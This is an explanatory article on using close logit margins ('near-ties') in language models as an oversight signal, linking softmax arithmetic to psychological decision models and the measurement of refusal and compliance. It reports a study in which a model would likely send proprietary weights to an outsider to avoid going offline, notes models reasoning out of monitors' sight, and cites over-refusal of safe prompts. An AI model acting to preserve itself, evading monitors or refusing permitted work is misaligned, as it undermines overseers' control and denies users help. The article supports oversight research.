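# Detecting Near-Ties in Language Model Decisions as a Signal for Oversight

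## What a near-tie is and why an overseer would look for one

At each step in writing an answer, a language model scores many possible continuations before one becomes output. Often one scores far higher than the rest, but sometimes two that would take the answer in opposite directions, such as refusing a request or carrying it out, score almost the same. A near-tie is a decision in which a small change in sampling, wording or internal state would have produced the other outcome. Researchers have long studied close decisions in people and animals, and much of this work builds on evidence accumulation, the idea that noisy evidence for each option adds up until one option reaches a threshold. Near-ties in language models are also of practical interest, because the people who supervise these systems have to decide which outputs to check more closely.

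Two harmful requests can both draw the reply "I can't help with that" even if the model was much more likely to comply with one than the other. Suppose the model could only refuse or comply, and the probability of refusal was 0.55 for the first request and 0.993 for the second. An overseer who reads only the replies would miss this difference, but if a thousand people sent each request, about 450 would get the harmful answer to the first and about 7 would get it to the second.

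The overseer may be a person or another program. In its *Technical primer* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes monitoring as a way to detect worrying behaviour and then trigger automated safeguards or a human review. A near-tie score would add information to that process that the finished text lacks.

### From scores to probabilities

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, usually a word or a piece of one. The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which may hold tens or hundreds of thousands. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a toy customer-support agent with four possible next tokens. Looking up the order has a logit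 of 2.5 and a probability of 0.637, escalating the case has 1.35 and 0.202, asking for clarification has 1.0 and 0.142, and denying the request has −1.0 and 0.019.

The system still has to pick a token. If it samples, it draws at random according to those probabilities, and the toy agent escalates about one time in five. Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest logit, however small its lead, so the agent looks up the order every time. Under greedy decoding, the two refusals above would look equally solid even to someone who repeated each request a hundred times, although the difference between them would still be visible in the logits.

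With only two options the arithmetic is short. Let *m* be the logit margin, the logit of option A minus the logit of option B. As Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, point out, softmax over two tokens depends on nothing except this difference. Temperature, written *T*, is a number by which the system divides the logits before applying softmax, and higher values make the less likely option more frequent. Together:

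P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m/T))

| Logit margin | P(A) at temperature 1 | B per 1,000 samples at temperature 1 | P(A) at temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.550 | 450 | 0.571 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 119 | 0.946 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 7 | 0.999 |

The middle row shows why a probability alone can mislead. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 raises the probability for a margin of 2 from 0.881 to 0.946, so users will see fewer bad answers, but the model's own scores have not changed. An exact tie, with a margin of zero, stays at 0.5 at any temperature. Even the low rate in the last row, about seven in a thousand, produces roughly 6,700 harmful answers over a million such requests.

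When there are more than two candidates, the formula gives only the split between the two being compared. In the toy agent, the margin between looking up the order and escalating is 1.15, which would give probabilities of 0.76 and 0.24 if those were the only choices. The actual probability of looking up the order is 0.637, because the other two tokens also have some probability. Two tokens can therefore tie exactly while both are very unlikely, and such a tie means little.

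The formula also explains why small disturbances have the most effect when the probability is near 0.5. Adding 0.1 to a margin of 0.2 raises the probability from 0.550 to 0.574, but adding it to a margin of 5 raises the probability only from 0.9933 to 0.9939. Fu and colleagues saw this pattern when they ran four open models 50 times on the same prompts while varying the other prompts that the hardware processed alongside them. The logits varied by similar amounts whatever the probability, but the probabilities moved noticeably only when they lay between about 0.1 and 0.9.

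The same model can produce slightly different logits for the same prompt because computers round their numbers, which makes the result of a long sum depend slightly on the order of the additions. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that on fast hardware this order depends on the size of the job, so a prompt that runs in a batch can get very slightly different logits from the same prompt run alone. If the top two logits are close enough, this difference changes which one is higher.

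Khan and Kumar R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, measured how often this happens in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. They generated 150 answers greedily, one token at a time, and then again with a common speed-up that checks four guessed tokens in one pass. The two procedures should in theory give the same answers, but 60% of the answers differed. Across this and two similar changes of procedure, they found 296 places where an answer first split from the original. At every one, the top two logits were within 0.375 of each other, compared with a median gap of 3.12 over all positions. *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) reports a similar median gap, 3.0 over 30,000 positions, and gaps of at most 0.023 where its outputs split.

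Rounding error is about the smallest disturbance a model encounters, so the decisions it changes are extremely close near-ties. A reworded prompt could presumably change decisions with a much wider margin. More precise arithmetic removes most of the rounding problem. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), over 90% of one model's answers to a set of maths problems diverged in a 16-bit number format, against 2.2% in a 32-bit one. The extra precision makes the answer repeat reliably, but the scores are just as close as before, so the decision is still a near-tie.

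### Fragile refusals and correctable failures

What an overseer should do with a near-tie depends on which side won.

If the safe option won, a near-tie is a sign that the good behaviour was fragile, since another draw or a slightly different phrasing might have produced the harmful answer. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found harmful requests that a model refuses under one random seed or temperature and answers under another. The current output is safe and needs no correction, but the model might give a harmful answer the next time somebody sends the same request or a similar one.

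If the harmful option wins only narrowly, the overseer still has to stop that output, but because the margin is small, a modest intervention might be enough to make the model refuse in similar cases. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) offers some support for this. It examined harmful prompts that a model answered at first and refused after an intervention. These prompts appear to have started out closer to the decision boundary, as measured by the distance between a classifier's score and its threshold.

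That result is encouraging but not very surprising. Any correction of limited size will move the cases nearest the boundary across it first, from both sides. The same paper found that harmless prompts the model began to refuse needlessly also lay closer to the boundary than those it kept answering. Such refusals can become common. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), the version of a model with the fewest harmful responses also refused 74% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a set of questions for catching needless refusals. So a "nearly safe" case is a reason to try a correction and then check what else it changed.

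Neither use helps with a harmful answer that the model gave with high probability. If a model complies with a dangerous request at a probability of 0.993, a filter that flags only near-ties will let the answer through. A near-tie score can therefore supplement a check of the output's content, but it can't replace one.

### Ties between tokens, outcomes and internal states

So far each option has been a single token. Real refusals and answers span whole sentences and come from a long internal computation, so a near-tie can occur between tokens, between whole outcomes, or between internal states. A near-tie at one level may not be a near-tie at another.

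Near-ties between tokens are common, and most are probably trivial. In Khan and Kumar R's data, 8.1% of positions had a gap of 0.25 or less. The answers came from a small model working through school maths and science questions and averaged 125 tokens, so each contained about ten such near-ties on average. Few of these can have been meaningful decisions, and many must have been choices like "The" against "This". *Text Speeding Itself Up* hints at the same conclusion, since two thirds of its divergent texts later shared a run of eight tokens with the original.

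The probability of an outcome differs from the probability of a token, because many texts amount to the same refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) estimates the probability of refusal from a fixed list of refusal phrases, multiplying the token probabilities within each phrase and adding up the results. Refusals worded in other ways aren't counted. For example, suppose a reply can open with "Sure" at probability 0.4, or with "No", "Sorry" or "Unfortunately" at 0.2 each, and that the opening settles whether the model complies. "Sure" leads each rival by a log-probability margin of 0.69, so greedy decoding always complies. But the total probability of refusal is 0.6, so a system that samples will usually refuse.

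*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) uses another way to measure outcomes. It pairs one helpful response with one refusal and compares the log-likelihoods that the model assigns to them. This gives a margin between whole responses, but it uses a single refusal text to represent all other refusals.

Sometimes a single token is a good enough proxy for the outcome. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B the token "I" opens the large majority of refusals and almost none of the compliant answers. *SDialog* (2025) reports that a closely related model gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token of its reply to harmful requests. For models like these, the first token carries most of the information about the outcome, but not all of it. As *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) puts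 it, "An opener is a propensity, not a guarantee." A choice that looks like mere wording can also affect the outcome. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) studied a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and found that on some prompts, opening sentences with nearly the same meaning consistently led to different outcomes.

A transformer, the standard design for language models, scores possible next tokens by passing the text through a stack of layers, each of which is one round of processing. Every layer reads from and adds to the residual stream, a vector at each token position, and the model computes the logits from the stream's final state. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some property from these internal vectors, such as whether the model is about to refuse. In principle, a probe could detect a tie between two options halfway through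 the layers even when the final logits are far apart.

Overseers have more reason to want such readings than a year ago, because AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models tested had managed problems that would take about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better base models, so it will probably keep growing.

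Internal readings can also contradict what the model goes on to do. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) trained a probe for refusal and applied it to models that write out their reasoning. In the poorly aligned ones, the refusal score stayed high through the reasoning but dropped abruptly at the last few tokens, and the model then complied. An overseer who saw only the scores from the middle of the reasoning would have expected a refusal. The paper describes the drop as a change in the model's intention, which may be too strong. Its probe learned refusals from harmful requests and non-refusals from ordinary chat, so a high score could partly reflect a harmful topic rather than a coming refusal.

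Any such score, whether it comes from a probe or from the logits, needs grading, and there are two separate things to grade. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Khan and Kumar R used it to ask which signal best picks out the positions where rounding changes the top token, 71 of them among 5,253. The logit margin scored 0.993. Entropy, which measures how widely the probability spreads over all the tokens, scored 0.922. (The margin had a head start here, since a tiny error can only reverse a tiny gap.)

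A score is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the cases it puts at 0.7 turn out positive. A detector can rank cases well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Halving every probability it gives leaves its AUROC unchanged, because the order of the cases stays the same, but destroys any calibration it had. The first refusal's probability of 0.55 is accurate in the narrow sense that sampling at temperature 1 would produce that refusal about 55% of the time. Confidence concerns whether refusing was the correct response, and low confidence does not necessarily mean that two strong options were in conflict.

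## How decision science explains close calls

Psychologists faced a version of the overseer's problem long before language models existed. When a person picks one of two options, an experimenter can record the choice and how long it took, but not how close the other option came to being chosen. To estimate that, researchers build mathematical models of how people choose and test them against choices, response times and recordings of brain activity. These models define a near-tie precisely, and some also distinguish a choice between two strong options from a choice between two weak ones.

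### Drift, noise and two boundaries

In a common laboratory task, a person or a monkey watches a field of moving dots. Some move together to the left or right while the others jump at random, and the viewer has to report the shared direction. The decision is hard when only a few dots move together.

The drift-diffusion model describes such a decision with a single number, the accumulated evidence for option A minus the accumulated evidence for option B. In slightly different symbols from those of Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, it works like this:

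1. The total starts at zero, so neither option has a head start.
2. In each short interval *dt*, the total changes by *v dt* plus a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of *s*√*dt*. The drift *v* is the average push towards A, and *s* is the size of the noise.
3. The process stops when the total reaches +*a*, which means choosing A, or −*a*, which means choosing B.

With *s* = 1, a drift of 0.1 and steps of 0.01 time units, the average push per step is 0.001, while the random part has a standard deviation of 0.1, a hundred times larger. The total therefore wanders widely and often ends at the wrong boundary. With a drift of 2, the push is twenty times stronger, and the total nearly always ends at +*a*, though it still wobbles on the way.

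Two short formulas give the average behaviour:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2va/s²))

Mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(va/s²)

The function tanh is almost equal to its input when the input is small, and levels off at 1 when the input is large. As the drift shrinks towards zero, the mean time therefore approaches a ceiling of *a*²/*s*². With *a* and *s* both set to 1, and time in arbitrary units, the formulas give these values:

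| Drift *v* | Log-odds of A | P(A) | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.997 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.924 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.762 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.482 |

The log-odds, log(P(A)/P(B)), here equal 2*va*/*s*². This quantity plays the same role as the logit margin divided by temperature when a language model samples between two tokens. A drift of 0.1 gives the same 0.55 probability of choosing A as a margin of 0.2 at temperature 1.

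Raising the boundary has the same effect on the probabilities as lowering the temperature, but it makes decisions slower. If the boundary *a* goes from 1 to 3 with a drift of 0.1, the probability of A rises from 0.55 to 0.65 and the mean decision time rises from 1.0 to 8.7. More of the noise averages out over the longer time. Lowering a model's temperature takes no extra time and gathers no extra evidence.

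The diffusion model grew out of a statistical test that Barnard and Wald developed independently during the Second World War for deciding between two hypotheses as data come in. Bogacz and colleagues explain that no other procedure with the same error rate reaches a decision sooner on average than this test. This is one reason psychologists treat the model as a reference point. The other is that the model fits observed behavior. Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005), in *The effect of stimulus strength on the speed and accuracy*, fitted both formulas at once to the choices and response times of two monkeys doing the dots task. The monkeys performed at chance and responded most slowly when the dots had no common motion, and they were fast and nearly perfect when the motion was strong.

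Slowness is therefore an imprecise sign of a close call. Palmer and colleagues calculated that when accuracy is 75%, the mean response time is already 91% of the way from its fastest value to its slowest, so even closer decisions take hardly any longer. Individual times also vary a lot. At a drift of 0.1, their standard deviation is about 0.8 and their mean is 1.0, so one slow answer is weak evidence that the decision was close. Language models lack even this cue in its simple form, because a standard transformer does the same amount of computation for a token whether the margin is 0.2 or 5, though something like progress through the layers might stand in for time.

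A lopsided choice probability can also come from a biased starting point rather than from evidence. Suppose the drift is zero, meaning the stimulus favors neither option, but the total starts at 0.5, halfway to the boundary for A. The model then chooses A 75% of the time, the same rate that an unbiased start and a drift of about 0.55 would give.

### Whether the brain adds up evidence at all

The diffusion model predicts that weak evidence makes choices slower and less accurate, and experiments show this pattern. However, a brain that did not add up evidence over time could also produce it.

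In what psychologists call extrema detection, a decision maker takes noisy samples one at a time and chooses A as soon as one exceeds 2, or B as soon as one falls below −2. Every less extreme sample is forgotten. If the samples have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.1, the decision maker chooses A about 62% of the time, after 21 samples on average. If the mean is 1, that rises to 99%, after about 6 samples. Extrema detection can be very hard to distinguish from accumulation.

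Hajimohammadi, Mohr and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Probing the role of sequential sampling and integration in decisions*. Sixteen people watched two overlaid striped patterns for 1.6 seconds and then reported which had the higher contrast. On 80% of trials the difference was slight and lasted for 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 or the full 1.6 seconds. Nobody told the participants that it could disappear early. Accuracy rose with every increase in duration, which counts against the idea that people judged from a single random glimpse, and a model based on that idea fitted poorly. But an accumulation model and several extrema models fitted the rise about equally well.

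The experimenters then examined an electrical signal at the scalp that builds up while people decide. It ruled out some but not all of the extrema models. In the best remaining one, the brain emits a brief signal of fixed shape when the first extreme sample arrives. The arrival time differs from trial to trial, so the average over many trials is a smooth ramp that looks just like evidence building up. Signals of the brain preparing a hand movement didn't show which of the two models was right, since each captured only some of their features.

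Accumulation has firmer support in other settings. Hajimohammadi and colleagues cite tasks in which people combine a few separate, highly variable pieces of evidence over tens of seconds. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 publications on decisions in traffic, such as when to brake or cross a road. Several comparisons favoured accumulation over a fixed delay or a threshold on momentary evidence, but accumulation models did not consistently beat other kinds, and most of the publications did not test their models on new data.

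This dispute matters less for near-ties in language models, because the useful part of the theory broadly holds whether or not anything accumulates. That part is the claim that a choice probability reflects the size of a lead relative to the noise. As with the ramp, though, a measurement that climbs smoothly when averaged over many prompts could come from abrupt switches at different points in the individual cases.

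### Separate totals and competition

The diffusion model's more important limitation here is that it represents only the difference in support between the options, not how much support each one has.

Race models keep a separate total of evidence for each option, and the first total to reach a threshold wins. In the purest version, the totals don't affect each other. Bogacz and colleagues analysed six models and found that all but the race model could be reduced to the diffusion model under some choice of settings.

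Teodorescu and Usher (2013), in *Disentangling Decision Models*, use runners to explain the difference between a race and a competition. Suppose a fast runner races a slow runner and then a medium one, and the runners can't affect each other. The winning time is better on average in the second race, because the medium runner sometimes wins with a decent time when the fast runner has a bad day. Now suppose a runner who gets close to the leader can pull on the leader's shirt. The second race is now slower than the first, because the medium runner gets close more often than the slow one.

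The comparison suggests an experiment in which researchers strengthen the losing option, leave the winning one alone, and see whether decisions speed up or slow down. The moving dots are unsuitable for this because more dots moving left means less evidence for right, so Teodorescu and Usher used displays in which they could adjust each option separately. Their results across three studies favoured competition, and they concluded that it probably happens late, between the accumulated totals rather than the incoming signals.

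The best-known model of this kind is the leaky competing accumulator, which Usher and McClelland introduced in *The time course of perceptual choice* (2001). Each total *X* receives an input *I*, loses a fraction λ of itself at each step (the leak) and loses a further amount, β times the rival's total (the inhibition):

Change in X₁ = I₁ − λX₁ − βX₂ + noise

Change in X₂ = I₂ − λX₂ − βX₁ + noise

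A total that would fall below zero stays at zero, because neurons can't fire at a negative rate. Leaving that rule aside, the model becomes easier to understand after subtracting one equation from the other and then adding them:

Change in (X₁ − X₂) = (I₁ − I₂) + (β − λ)(X₁ − X₂) + noise

Change in (X₁ + X₂) = (I₁ + I₂) − (β + λ)(X₁ + X₂) + noise

When leak and inhibition are equal, the middle term of the difference equation vanishes, leaving the diffusion model with a drift of *I*₁ − *I*₂. The sum rises until the leak and inhibition cancel the inputs, then hovers around (*I*₁ + *I*₂)/(β + λ). With λ = β = 0.5, inputs of 0.9 and 0.8 produce a sum of about 1.7, and inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 produce a sum of about 0.3, yet both pairs give the difference the same drift of 0.1. The model therefore represents which option is ahead separately from how strongly the options are supported overall.

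If inhibition is stronger than the leak, a small early lead, perhaps due to noise, suppresses the competing option and grows, so a decision that began as a near-tie can end with a wide gap. If the leak is stronger, early evidence fades and later evidence counts for more.

People's choices seem to depend on more than the difference in value between the options. *Single-trial dynamics explain magnitude sensitive decision making* discusses choices in which the chooser receives whatever the selected option is worth. When both options are good, deliberating for long wastes time for little gain, so the theory predicts faster choices as both values rise. Experiments provide some evidence for this. A diffusion model with fixed noise and boundaries that receives only the difference would predict no change in speed if both values rose equally.

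### Confidence and changes of mind

Keeping separate totals also allows a simple account of confidence. In the diffusion model, the difference at the moment of decision is always exactly *a*, so a person would need some other clue, such as how long the decision took, to tell an easy decision from a hard one. In a race, the winner's total is always at the threshold, but the loser's can be anything below it. The psychologist Douglas Vickers proposed that confidence reflects the gap between the two totals, which he called the balance of evidence.

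Suppose the threshold is 10. If the loser has reached 2, the balance is 8 and the person feels sure. If the loser has reached 9, the balance is 1 and the person feels that the decision could have gone the other way. Statistical accounts define decision confidence as the probability of being correct. The balance is a different quantity, but the two will often rise and fall together.

With a fixed threshold, a small balance always means that the losing option had strong support. This no longer holds if the person has to answer at a set time, even if neither total has reached the threshold. Totals of 3 and 2 then give the same balance as totals of 10 and 9. Bogacz and colleagues call answering at a set time the interrogation paradigm, and answering when ready free response. A language model producing a token is closer to interrogation, because it must output a full set of logits after the last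 layer, however little support any option has. A small gap could therefore mean two strong candidates or two weak ones.

Decisions can also change after the first commitment. Botvinick, Braver and colleagues point out in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control* (2001) that many mistakes in fast tasks happen because the hand starts to move before the brain has finished processing the stimulus. Processing continues, and the correct response can become active while the wrong one is still under way. They describe an experiment by Gehring and Fencsik in which people pressed a button with the left hand for one target and the right hand for another. People often corrected their mistakes, and recordings of muscle activity showed that the wrong and correct movements typically overlapped.

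A small extension of the diffusion model predicts when such reversals occur. Suppose that evidence already on its way through the senses keeps arriving for half a time unit after the total reaches a boundary, and that the person reverses the choice if the total is then on the other side of zero. With *a* = *s* = 1, reversals happen in about 8% of decisions when the drift is 0.1 and about 1% when it is 2.

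Changes of mind are more common in near-ties, but they help less. At the low drift, 4.0% of decisions change from wrong to right and 3.8% from right to wrong, so accuracy barely improves. At the high drift, the figures are 0.9% and 0.2%, and since fewer than 2% of first choices were wrong, the late evidence corrects about half of all mistakes. A reversal is therefore reasonable evidence that a decision was close, or that the first response was hasty, but poor evidence that the second answer is better.

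### Conflict as the product of two activations

Botvinick and colleagues proposed that the brain determines that a task needs more attention by monitoring conflict, which they define as the simultaneous activation of incompatible responses. When conflict rises, the monitoring system signals other regions to exert more control.

In the Stroop task, the classic example, a person sees the word "red" printed in green and has to name the print colour. Reading is so automatic that "red" becomes active alongside "green", and the answer takes longer than it would for a matching word. Brain scans show more activity during such trials in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. The same region becomes more active when people have to choose among several acceptable responses, such as verbs that go with a given noun. The extra activity was no longer detectable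 after people had practised the same nouns several times, when one verb presumably came to mind first, but it returned with a new list of nouns.

To turn the idea into a number, Botvinick and colleagues began with three requirements from the earlier work of the psychologist Daniel Berlyne. A measure of conflict should increase with the absolute activation of the competing responses and with how many there are, and it should be highest when their activations are equal. They chose a quantity called Hopfield energy, which multiplies the activations of each connected pair of units and weights the product by the strength of the connection. For two units that inhibit each other, it comes down to a product, apart from a constant factor:

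Conflict = (activation of A) × (activation of B)

| Support for A | Support for B | Difference | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.09 |

The top two rows are equally close, but conflict is 36 times higher in the first. An assistant might face the first kind of near-tie when a worried parent asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, if the question strongly activates both a helpful answer and a refusal. It might face the second when a request is so garbled that neither response gets much support. Measuring only the difference in support between the two responses wouldn't distinguish these cases, but an overseer would want to treat them differently, perhaps by asking a person to judge the first and asking the user to rephrase the second.

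The bottom row shows that the product can also mislead, because a clear win by 0.9 to 0.1 gets a higher conflict score than the near-tie between two weak options. The product therefore can't replace a measure of closeness, and a description of a close call needs both numbers.

How much the rows differ also depends on the formula. Berlyne's measure multiplied the average activation by the entropy of the options. If we divide each activation by the sum of the pair to get probabilities, this measure is 0.85 for the first row and 0.14 for the second, a ratio of about 6 instead of 36. Botvinick and colleagues preferred Hopfield energy partly because it does not require converting activations into probabilities, and they left open how a brain would measure conflict.

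### What the brain's conflict signal reflects

The anterior cingulate's response to conflict is less certain than the formula might suggest. In the diffusion model, close decisions take longer, so a region that stays active for as long as a decision lasts would show more total activity in difficult trials even if it did not respond to conflict.

The region may instead detect mistakes. Shortly after a person makes an error in a fast task, electrodes pick up a voltage dip that appears to come from the anterior cingulate or nearby. Botvinick and colleagues argue that the dip reflects conflict between the wrong response and the correct one, which arrives late. They cite experiments in which the dip also followed correct responses that the person then reversed. When participants had to wait two seconds before responding, errors produced no dip, presumably because the competition was over by then.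 An error detector should still have responded, so this is fairly good evidence for their view. Other findings are more ambiguous. In one study, people who watched for three kinds of change at once showed more activity than people who watched for one, but they also made more errors.

Other research links the same region to decision making more generally, and Botvinick's *Conflict monitoring and decision making* tries to reconcile that view with the conflict account. Both views could be right, since a conflict signal could be one of several inputs to a decision about what to do next.

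*A computational model of inhibitory control in frontal cortex and basal ganglia* (Wiecki and Frank, 2018) describes a simulated brain circuit that shows how such a signal could be used. When two incompatible eye movements become active together, the conflict signal excites a structure deep in the brain that makes every response harder to start, which is equivalent to raising the boundary in the diffusion model. The pause gives a slower, rule-based process time to suppress the habitual response and replace it. Monitoring a language model for near-ties would have a similar purpose, with a second check or a human reviewer in place of the slower process.

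Wiecki and Frank describe their signal as "conflict or entropy in choices", but conflict and entropy are different. Entropy depends only on how the support is divided between the options. Calculated from the same shares as before, it is 0.998 bits for supports of 0.9 and 0.8, and 0.918 bits for supports of 0.2 and 0.1, so it differs little between the strong pair and the weak one.

### What softmax discards

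With a language model the problem is worse, because softmax removes the overall level of support completely. Adding the same constant *c* to every logit multiplies every term in the calculation by *e*^*c*, and the factor cancels:

e^(z+c) / Σ e^(z+c) = e^z / Σ e^z

With two options, logits of 9 and 8 give the same probabilities as logits of 2 and 1, or −4 and −5. In each case, the first option has a probability of 0.731.

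Applying the conflict formula to the logits before softmax doesn't work either. The products of the three pairs are 72, 2 and 20, although the model would behave identically in each case. A logit of zero doesn't mean that a response is inactive, as an activation of zero does in Botvinick and colleagues' simulations.

Probabilities over the full vocabulary recover a little of the lost information. "Yes" and "No" have the same logit margin, 0.087, whether their probabilities are 0.48 and 0.44 or 0.012 and 0.011, but their combined probability distinguishes the two cases. Even so, the combined probability only measures support relative to other tokens. A model that supports nothing strongly can assign nearly all of its probability to two options because it supports everything else even less. Detecting conflict, in the sense of two strong and incompatible tendencies, requires measuring something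 inside the model for which zero means the tendency is absent.

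## Measuring the logit margin between two options

A language model's output shows how far apart two options are, but not how strongly the model supports either one in absolute terms. When a single token distinguishes the two answers, the gap can be measured by running the model once and subtracting one token's logit from the other's. It is harder to make sure that the two tokens represent the outcomes that matter and that the gap isn't caused by the layout of the question.

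### The measurement in five steps

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, made this measurement for hundreds of decisions. They gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, goals that it could achieve only by doing something harmful. In one case the goal is to avoid going offline for ten minutes, and the only way to achieve it is to send proprietary model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to an unauthorised outsider. The margin for such a case comes from five steps:

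1. Name the two outcomes. Here the model either sends the weights and stays online, or refuses and goes offline.
2. Find a single token for each outcome. The prompt lists the outcomes as options A and B, asks for a single letter and ends with "Final answer:", so the next token should be one of the letters.
3. Read the logits of both letters at that position and subtract the refusal's logit from the harmful option's. A positive margin favours harm and a negative one favours refusal.
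4. Swap the options, reword the question, and average the results. Jaipersaud and Creager used five wordings, such as "Which outcome would you prefer?", in both orders, which makes ten prompts per case.
5. Record how much probability the two letters have between them, because the margin means little if the model was about to write something else.

The last step is a separate check because Jaipersaud and Creager rescale the probabilities of the two letters to sum to 1. The margin *d* then determines the probability of the harmful letter through the two-option softmax at temperature 1. For the case about the weights, that probability averaged 0.84 over the ten prompts.

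Averaging the margins can give a different result from averaging the probabilities. Suppose one prompt gives a margin of 6 and another gives −2. The average margin is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88 and suggests a fairly clear preference. But the two probabilities are 0.998 and 0.119, and their average of 0.56 suggests a near-tie, although neither prompt was very close on its own. The ten separate margins are therefore worth keeping as well as their average.

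There is no agreed cut-off for a near-tie. One reasonable approach is to decide how often the losing option would have to be sampled to cause concern, and derive the cut-off from that rate. If the rate is 10% at temperature 1, a decision counts as a near-tie when its margin is within 2.2 of zero.

### What access the measurement needs

Anyone who runs an open model can read all of its logits. Users of a hosted model can read only what the provider returns, but log-probabilities for the two options are enough to calculate the margin. Log-probabilities differ from logits only by a shared constant, which cancels when one option's value is subtracted from the other's. For example, log-probabilities of −0.6 and −0.8 give a margin of 0.2.

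Providers that return log-probabilities usually return only the highest few. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) requested the top 20 for each survey question and had to estimate the probability of any option missing from that list. It divided the leftover probability evenly between the missing options, but capped each one at the probability of the least likely option on the list.

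This limit is less of a problem for finding near-ties than it sounds. A token outside the top 20 is less likely than any token in it. If one option has a probability of 0.6, the other is missing, and the twentieth token has a probability of 0.0001, the margin must be at least 8.7, so the decision wasn't close. If both options are missing, the prompt has failed to get an answer in the requested form.

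Jaipersaud and Creager point out that many providers return no token probabilities. In that case, the only way to estimate the balance between the options is to sample many answers and count how often each option appears.

### When the options have no letters

To measure how close a chatbot came to refusing a request, researchers have mostly looked at how its reply would begin, because users don't label the possible replies A and B.

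*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) introduced a widely copied version. For each family of models, it lists the tokens that usually open a refusal. For Llama 3 the list has only one entry, "I", as in "I cannot". For Qwen's chat models it has two, the first tokens of "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". Adding up the probabilities of the listed tokens gives P(refusal), and the score is its log-odds:

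Refusal score = log( P(refusal) / (1 − P(refusal)) )

The researchers used the score to save computing time, since it needs only one token position and no finished reply. It let them discard harmful prompts that scored below zero and harmless ones that scored above zero, and test interventions quickly. They were not particularly interested in prompts that scored near zero, which are the ones that matter for detecting near-ties.

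This score sets the refusal tokens against the whole of the remaining vocabulary, including tokens that don't settle anything. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) instead compares two lists, one of refusal openers and one of compliance openers such as "Sure" and "Here". With *z* for a token's logit, the margin is:

*G* = log Σ e^*z* (refusal openers) − log Σ e^*z* (compliance openers)

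Suppose the refusal openers have a total probability of 0.3, the compliance openers also have 0.3, and tokens on neither list have the other 0.4. The two-list margin is exactly zero, which indicates a tie, while the log-odds score is −0.85, which looks like a moderate lean towards compliance. Both numbers are correct, but only the two-list margin compares the two outcomes with each other. It should be reported with a note that 40% of the probability is on neither list.

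Both scores depend on how consistently the model opens its replies. In the audio study, all 300 refusals by one model began with "I'm", and none of its 180 compliant answers began with "I". Other models and other kinds of refusal are less consistent. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used the log-probability of "I can't" as its measure for a small Llama model. The phrase covered about 88% of refusals, but the score's AUROC was only 0.764. This may be partly because the paper also counted replies that redirect the user or correct a premise as refusals. Users would still experience many of those replies as refusals, and a margin based on "I can't" would not separate them well from compliant answers.

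### Option order

Labelling the options removes the need to guess how the model's answer will begin, but it introduces a bias. Models often favour a particular letter or list position regardless of the option's content.

Averaging the margin over both orders of the options can cancel the effect of layout. Suppose the content of the options contributes *c* to the margin, and the layout adds *b* when the harmful option comes first and subtracts *b* when it comes second. The two orders then give margins of *c* + *b* and *c* − *b*. Their average is *c*, and half their difference is *b*.

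If the margins in the two prompts are 0.4 and 0, the average is 0.2 and the layout hardly matters. If they are 5.2 and −4.8, the average is also 0.2, but the model was almost certain in both prompts and chose the same letter twice. Someone who looked only at the average would mistake this for a close judgement.

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found that this happens in practice. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas with no obviously correct answer and sampled each answer 40 times, 20 in each option order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B every time in both orders, so its average preference was exactly 0.50. Claude Fable 5 chose the same value 93% of the time, switching letters when the options switched places.

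Opus gave the same majority letter in both orders on 11 of the 18 dilemmas, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so on all 18. An indifferent model would match itself on about a third of the dilemmas, so 11 matches would be unlikely by chance and 18 would be virtually impossible. When Won and colleagues used the providers' own interfaces and let the models reason first, the share of matches fell to 22% for both. These results come from samples rather than logits, but logit margins averaged over the two orders have the same weakness. The remedy is to examine each order separately before averaging.

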